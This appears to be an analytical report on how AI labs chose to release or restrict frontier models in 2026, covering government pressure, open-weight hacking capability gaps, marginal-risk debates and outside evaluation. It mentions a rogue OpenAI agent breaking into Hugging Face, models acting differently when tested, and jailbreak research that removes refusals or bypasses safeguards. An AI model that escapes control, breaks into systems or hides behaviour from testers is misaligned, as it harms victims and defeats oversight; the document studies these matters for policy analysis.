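One less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was short of computers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that heavy use of Astra had already forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Idle training computers might have helped serve existing subscribers. But a shortage doesn't explain well why OpenAI would hold back a new model for behaving badly.

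Pressure from investors complicates the safety explanation more seriously. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both labs as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were safe. Another break-in by a runaway agent could have hurt OpenAI's plans to sell shares. The pause also didn't affect OpenAI's current income, since it kept selling GPT-6 Astra. It had released that model widely even after rating its hacking ability "critical", though it limited the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers. Safety still seems the best explanation for the pause, but the pause shows that OpenAI was willing to delay its next product, which is easier than withdrawing one that customers are paying for.

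### Secrecy about broken cryptography

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

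Anthropic had been much more open about similar work. In July its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital-signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards on November 30, and that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

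The December findings differed because they concerned cryptography people rely on now. A lab seeking attention would have wanted to publish them most, since few results could advertise a model better, so security explains the secrecy much better than profit does.

The labs lost no sales by keeping quiet, however, so the case does not show that they would put security ahead of revenue. It also does not show whether they acted on their own judgement or under official pressure. The labs say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they then consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Caputo and colleagues describe the companies' and officials' statements that day as coordinated.

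### When the government decides

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that told officials to design a voluntary framework for AI models with strong hacking abilities. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order ruled out using its section on the framework to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

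Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic, ordering it to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

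Anthropic believed that officials were reacting to a jailbreak of Fable that mostly involved asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing without a jailbreak. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department withdrew the export controls at the end of June after reviewing the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

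Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the government's role more mildly, saying that the company had told the government about the partners' participation.

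GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of government pressure because OpenAI's own preference is on record. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. The company had also judged that the model fell below its critical threshold for hacking ability. So neither its sales nor its safety rules called for such a small launch. The restrictions ended in early July.

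Officials deny running a licensing system. One told Axios that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The Center is a strong critic of Trump, but its interpretation is plausible because OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use new frontier models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). As of mid-October, the government had still not published its framework (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

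Government pressure does not explain everything the labs did in 2026. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the executive order. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". OpenAI had kept the weights of its best models private for six years before officials showed any interest in who could use them.

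### Scarce computers and founders' beliefs

A shortage of computing power can look like caution, because both can lead a lab to limit a model to selected customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 announcement included both. The ordinary version went to a few partners at the government's request, and OpenAI planned to limit a much faster version, running on Cerebras chips, to selected customers until it had more capacity. But scarcity is a poor explanation for Anthropic's checks on whether Mythos customers are security researchers, because a lab short of computing power can raise prices or keep a waiting list instead.

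The founders' beliefs may matter more, and some of them predate OpenAI's commercial business. In January 2016, when OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, Sutskever wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as the laboratory got closer to building powerful AI. He worried that an unscrupulous developer might otherwise use its work to build something unsafe. But he thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped OpenAI compete for recruits. OpenAI published the email years later during a dispute with Elon Musk.

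People can also bring their beliefs with them when they move between companies. Three of the seven people credited with the original GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. Seven years after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over concerns about misuse, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for a similar reason. This history makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its concern to suit its business.

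Other beliefs have changed when it suited the developer's business. After DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, Altman admitted that his company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. Fortune (2025) quoted Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, who thought OpenAI was responding to a market in which profits were moving from models to the products built on them. Rao may have been right, and Altman may also have been sincere.

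### How much profit explains

Profit is the best explanation for the choices that have lasted longest. Since 2020, OpenAI has sold access to its best language models without releasing their weights, and since 2023 it has said little about its methods. These policies mostly did not loosen when rivals published similar models or when OpenAI stopped selling an old one, though they should have if safety were the main reason. The main exception, gpt-oss, was weaker than what OpenAI was about to sell.

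The commercial explanation is much worse at predicting when a lab will release a model and who will get it first. It fails to predict the staged release of GPT-2 or the secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses. An observer relying on it in June 2026 would have wrongly expected Fable 5 to stay on sale and GPT-5.6 to reach everyone at once. The September pause is weaker evidence against it, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid another incident.

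So far, safety concerns have mostly led labs to delay sales, add safeguards or choose their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have not permanently given up a profitable kind of model while a competitor went on selling it. Doing so would cost them far more than anything their principles have required so far, and given their record, it would be unwise to assume that they would do it.

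## How release choices affect the spread of dangerous capabilities

Restricting a dangerous model achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one a few weeks later. The value of the delays and safeguards of 2026 therefore depends on how quickly people without any lab's approval got access to the same capabilities.

### How a capability gets out

A new ability can spread beyond its first developer in several ways. A rival can develop it independently, as at least five groups did with GPT-2. Departing staff or a published paper can reveal the method. A competitor can train on the model's answers, a thief can take the weights, or a developer whose model has the ability can publish the weights.

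Rediscovery, leaked methods and copying usually give a dangerous capability to one more developer, which then makes its own decision about release. A thief may prefer to keep a stolen model secret. Only publication is meant to reach everyone, and it often comes last, after one of the other routes.

OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step, in September 2024 and hid both its training method and its full reasoning. DeepSeek then built a comparable model, R1, and in January 2025 published the weights along with a paper on how it had trained the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model with the same score. That is exactly the time between the two releases, so OpenAI's secrecy gave it a lead of about four months.

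Announcing a capability also helps rivals, because they learn that the problem can be solved. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but described what it could do. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai may have planned this before April, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's announcement influenced it.

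### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when its weights were published. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so figures from different dates are hard to compare. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

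Other measurements of general ability give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, estimates 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

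Hacking ability matters more for safety than general ability does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and as well on the simulated networks as closed models released nearly seven months before it. The networks had no human defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

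Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into a single score. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
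| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a hacking gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on AISI's tests. Barry's later figure is slightly longer, but it comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. None of these measurements includes models that labs have built but not released, so the gap with the leading labs' internal models is probably greater.

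### How much time restricted access gave defenders

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program and building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's score on about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

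These figures allow a rough estimate of the defenders' head start, which began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, and ends when anyone can download a model that builds exploits equally well. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about open-weight models.

| Assumption | An equal open-weight model arrives | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 already counts as equal | August 28, 2026 | Under 5 months |
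| Open models match each closed model after the usual 6–7 months | October or November 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open models stay 6–7 months behind the old trend, which Mythos Preview beat by 7 months | May or June 2027 | 13–14 months |

With Epoch AI's full confidence interval, the last estimate becomes 9 to 20 months.

Anthropic's researchers favour the shortest estimate. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, the ability that had worried Anthropic. But a model can have this ability without being equally good at it. In Z.ai's own results, reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, the model slightly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. The security firm Irregular found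 that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model.

Barry's measurement doesn't settle the matter, because a few weeks make a large difference. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October instead, which gives late March or April, around when Mythos Preview appeared. Since GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 at exploitation, a head start of more than five months seems likely, though 13 months looks optimistic.

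Most of this time came from keeping the weights private. Access was limited to approved users for only 63 days, until Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards. The defenders' advantage continued after June if those safeguards stopped attackers, but it would have lasted only about two months if an attacker got past them.

Anthropic's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. It warned that extra spending might explain much of the rise, because Anthropic was giving away computing time and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that many programs use to transfer data.

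Defenders also have to repair each flaw and get the repair to users. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for six versions at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix therefore gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and a head start of several months helps a hospital much less if it updates its equipment once a year.

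### What changes once the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can modify them extensively and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw them or see how people use them.

Nobody can recall the copies of an openly released model, so developers testing it before release have to anticipate what people will be able to do with it for years, including with tools that do not exist yet.

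Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, work only where someone chooses to run them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves some protection in the weights, but people with the weights can often undo it fairly easily. The protection may be weak even if nobody alters the weights. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on protected Claude models. Anthropic chose the tests and competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, but others have reported similar weaknesses. The French non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

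Some monitoring is still possible at first. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which Cornelißen calls brutal, so many users will rent computers or pay a company to host the model. A host can look for misuse and close accounts if it chooses to. This protection weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year, so a capability that needs a data centre now may soon run on a user's own computer, where no host can monitor it.

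The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the same three reasons for treating open weights as a distinct problem. It also notes that several labs added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A lab that sells access can keep such precautions in place, but a developer that publishes weights can't stop users from removing them.

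### Arguments about marginal risk

None of this shows that a particular release will do much harm. Attackers already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools and other AI models. Kapoor and colleagues argue for assessing a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing tools.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating how much open models add to the risk of misuse. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model can give accurate information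 about dangerous viruses without checking whether the same information is online.

They worked through two cases. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because open image models made such pictures much easier to produce, had already caused documented harm, and could run on a phone.

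The first judgement no longer holds up well, though the method behind it does. Kapoor and colleagues said the judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. The first assumption still mostly holds, partly because labs have restricted access, but the second is now doubtful. Epoch AI thinks that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, defenders would probably have to make repairs much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

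Seger and colleagues argued for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Publishing ordinary software often makes it more secure because outsiders find flaws and the maintainers fix them. But with a highly capable AI model, the danger may come from the model working as intended, and a fix may not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Seger and colleagues supported open release for most models but thought the risks of some future ones could outweigh the benefits. For those, they recommended gradual release and other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving researchers special access.

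The two sides disagree mainly about who has to produce the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues want proof of added risk before people treat open models as especially dangerous. Seger and colleagues want developers to show that release is acceptably safe, since they cannot undo a mistaken release. Kapoor and colleagues' position is more sensible for a modest model that resembles many others. It is less persuasive for a model that would be the strongest available to download, because evidence of harm might appear only after release.

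Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also hide how much risk accumulates. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 5% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times the original level. Comparing each model with the risk level at a fixed date, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the total increase. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

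### Evidence of misuse

The clearest harm so far involves the sexualised images, and there is less evidence of harm from open-weight language models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malicious software called LameHug that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate commands to run on infected computers. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. LameHug accessed the model through Hugging Face's servers, so in this case Hugging Face could have blocked it.

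A year later, a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions show interest, but not that anyone carried out a successful attack that would have failed without the model.

Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts because the requests passed through its systems. Nobody could have done this if the attackers had run a model on their own computers. Counts of known incidents therefore tend to overstate the misuse of closed models relative to open ones.

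### Testing a model before giving it away

Testing only the version that a developer plans to publish can miss dangerous capabilities that others could add by retraining it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers imitated a capable attacker by retraining the larger gpt-oss model to be as useful as possible for biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. Compared with existing open-weight models, the retrained model did slightly better on some biology tests but did not advance the state of the art by much. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

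Testing a retrained version of gpt-oss is much better than checking whether the unmodified model refuses dangerous requests. Choosing a baseline is still difficult. A comparison with o3 shows whether the ability is new, but o3 came with monitoring and gpt-oss does not. The comparison with other open-weight models is more relevant to marginal risk, because attackers could already use those models without supervision. The results also depend on how well OpenAI retrained the model, and outsiders may later find better methods.

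On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that the hacking ability of its GLM-5.3 model had grown faster than expected. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards and let selected security partners use the model first. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both sides of the debate could cite the launch, because a Chinese developer had voluntarily delayed a release for safety but then published a model with strong hacking skills.

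The delay seems to have done little to protect the public version, because Fasano and colleagues easily got past its safeguards a month later. Its main benefit was probably the time it gave Z.ai's partners, but two weeks is much shorter than the months defenders may need to find flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

A model near the frontier attracts far more attention if it is open. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. The model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of web design and cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the launch dazzled developers and alarmed Silicon Valley. An open model a year behind the frontier gets no such reaction. Developers therefore gain the most commercially from openness when their model is most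 likely to add new risks.

A developer bears little of the harm from its models, and its share, which Commey calls χ, is probably lower for open weights than for paid access. A lab that sells access has records that victims, journalists and courts may ask about. If a criminal runs a downloaded model in private, investigators may never learn which model it was.

One developer's caution also does less to prevent the spread of a dangerous capability as more developers become able to release it. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten developers, it is 89%. Philosophers describe a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which people acting in good faith each judge for themselves whether a release is safe, and the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether it happens.

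Government rules have so far done little to correct these incentives. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but apparently does not cover open ones. If so, the extra work falls on developers of closed models, who can still withdraw them after release.

### Secrecy and racing

Secrecy about methods gives a leading lab more time, which it can choose to spend on safety. A lab that knows its rivals are months behind has time to delay a release, as OpenAI did in September. If every method leaked at once, the lab would lose its lead by delaying.

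When a lab keeps its progress secret, rivals may overestimate its lead and hurry to catch up. In the late 1950s, American officials believed the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than it was, and the United States expanded its own missile programme partly in response. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, offers some theoretical support for the opposite view. It models teams that can move faster by taking less care. The danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that finds out it is slightly behind has a stronger reason to cut corners than one that does not know where it stands. The model leaves out exaggerated fears like those of the 1950s, because it assumes that teams reason correctly about what they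 do not know.

A public release can make a race feel closer, as Kimi K3's did. Before the release, according to Axios, American AI leaders and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. That sense of security ended abruptly, but it was false and so a poor basis for caution.

The effect of secrecy depends on what a lab hides. Keeping a training recipe secret slows rivals and does little harm to public safety. Hiding safety methods or test results that show a model is dangerous doesn't usefully slow anyone down, and it leaves other developers to repeat mistakes. Labs can decide separately whether to publish each kind of information, so they could share safety methods while guarding the techniques that make their models more capable.

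### What openness does for defenders

Open models also help the people who defend and repair software. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to fight off the rogue OpenAI model. An open release can't be withdrawn, which is dangerous if the model is harmful but also lets defenders rely on a useful one. A hospital could check its private code with an open model without the risk of losing access to the model through an order like the one that took Mythos 5 offline in June.

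Open models are cheap too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. At these prices, small organisations that were not among Anthropic's partners can afford to test their own networks, but criminals can also afford to run attacks.

Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems, and they can search all of their code and watch for signs of an attack, but an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought this overstated the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue's argument fits a technology company with a skilled security team,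 but most other organisations are in the hospital's position.

Small specialised models offer some of the benefits with less risk. A model that finds flaws in code but is poor at exploiting them helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who need both skills. Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, that look for such flaws. The security startup AISLE says that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

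Developers of stronger general models could give defenders early access for much longer than two weeks, but they would lose some of their commercial advantage. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published it. If Moonshot had let only defenders use it for another three months, the model would have been about five months behind on release, and far fewer people would have been excited about it.

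## How release choices affect outside scrutiny

The release decision also determines who can check a developer's claims about its model. Outsiders may have expertise that the developer lacks, and they have less reason to overlook a fault that would delay a launch. Publishing the weights lets them examine the model closely but reveals very little about the company that made it.

### What each kind of access lets outsiders test

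| Access | What outsiders can test | What they cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | How the product on sale behaves, including whether its safeguards hold | What the model can do without safeguards, and models the lab has not released |
| Deeper API | The model without some safeguards, its full reasoning and sometimes unreleased versions | The model's internal workings, and how staff use and monitor it |
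| Weights | Internal workings and the effects of retraining, with tests that others can repeat | How the developer trained the model, and any stronger models it keeps |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company follows its own rules, and what went wrong during training | Anything the company chooses not to show |

Researchers need no special permission to use a public API. They can send a model thousands of prompts and count how often it gives dangerous instructions. But a refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than the model, so the test shows little about what a thief could do with the weights. Labs also hide most of a model's reasoning to prevent distillation, and they can retire a model, which stops anyone from repeating a study of it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, an early programming model that about a hundred research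 papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept access open for them.

Defences against copying can also take away research tools. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the token probabilities that OpenAI's API reported to recover one layer of the weights of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI then limited how customers could combine the features involved. Researchers use the same probabilities to measure how close a model came to giving a different answer.

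A lab can give selected outsiders deeper access through the same kind of channel. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, got this access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

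Researchers who have a model's weights can study how it produces its answers, and their findings can also expose flaws in closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of odd-looking text that made the models obey harmful requests. The method required the weights, but the strings also worked on some closed models, including ChatGPT.

What researchers learn from open weights can also help attackers. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. The finding improved understanding of how safety training works, but it also gave anyone with the weights a way to stop a model from refusing that takes little computing power.

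Nobody needs a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and measure its hacking ability. The institute's access to unreleased closed models depends on the labs. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

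Weights reveal little about training, however. If a model does well on a test, a researcher with only the weights will struggle to find out whether the questions were in its training data. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data, so a researcher can search it for the questions.

Tests of a finished model can miss some risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model may cause harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. And a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, because such problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator,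 one that works inside a company with access like an employee's, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

### What companies disclose by choice

Outsiders who get no special access depend on what a company publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies that build large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. It covers 100 kinds of information, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power the company used and how people use the finished model.

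The third edition came out in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, only slightly above the 37 of 2023. Much of the fall has a cause other than the same companies becoming more secretive.

| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year | 58 | 41 |
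| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| IBM and Writer | 60 | 84 |
| The other seven of the nine | 54 | 39 |
| The four scored for the first time | – | 22 |

The nine companies scored in both years lost only six points on average. The other 11 points, about two-thirds of the fall, arose because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Five companies that had averaged 63 dropped out, and xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba joined with scores between 14 and 32.

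Tougher criteria may explain some of the six-point fall among the nine companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new topics and raised the standard for several old ones. The total scores don't show how much of the fall came from these changes and how much from greater secrecy, but the criteria alone are a poor explanation for such different results. IBM rose by 31 points to 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while Amazon lost two points and Mistral lost 37.

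Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Such cooperation had produced most of the improvement in 2024, when companies disclosed new information at the researchers' request. The researchers collected the information themselves for Mistral and Anthropic, which had submitted reports in 2024. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

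Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta submitted its own report and was still publishing the weights of its main models, so the score didn't fall because Meta failed to take part or switched to closed models. A company can keep publishing its models' weights while disclosing much less about how it made the models.

Open-weight developers disclose more on average than closed ones, but two companies account for the difference. The five open-weight developers in the Index averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight closed developers. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

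IBM and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to businesses, which may matter more. The four companies that do averaged 68, compared with 29 for the other nine. A bank that buys a model must answer to its lawyers and regulators, so it is likely to ask where the training data came from. IBM also earns much of its money from software and services, so it would lose less than OpenAI if a rival learned from its disclosures. But four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

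The gaps in disclosure are mostly where the surveys of manufacturers suggest they would be. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and structure. Companies published far more about their own safety tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

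Competition discourages companies from disclosing more. An analyst quoted by Tech Brew (2025) said that rivals can use anything a developer discloses. Competition has also led some labs to impose reviews on research papers, which now leaves university researchers with less new knowledge to build on.

### The dispute over evaluators' reports

In September 2026 the leading labs promised to let outsiders examine them much more closely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

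In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026). The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. Proposals under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

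Another person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require information the lab considers valuable, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the amount of computing power behind a model may help an evaluator judge how quickly its abilities will grow, but it would also interest competitors. Reuters also reported that experts were concerned about labs choosing their own evaluators.

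*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms as they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

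Neither reply really contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it could approve some evaluators' reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. New firms do make mistakes, but a lab could correct them by commenting on a draft. OpenAI's position is easier to defend, though the power to remove any secret detail also lets a lab remove evidence for conclusions it dislikes.

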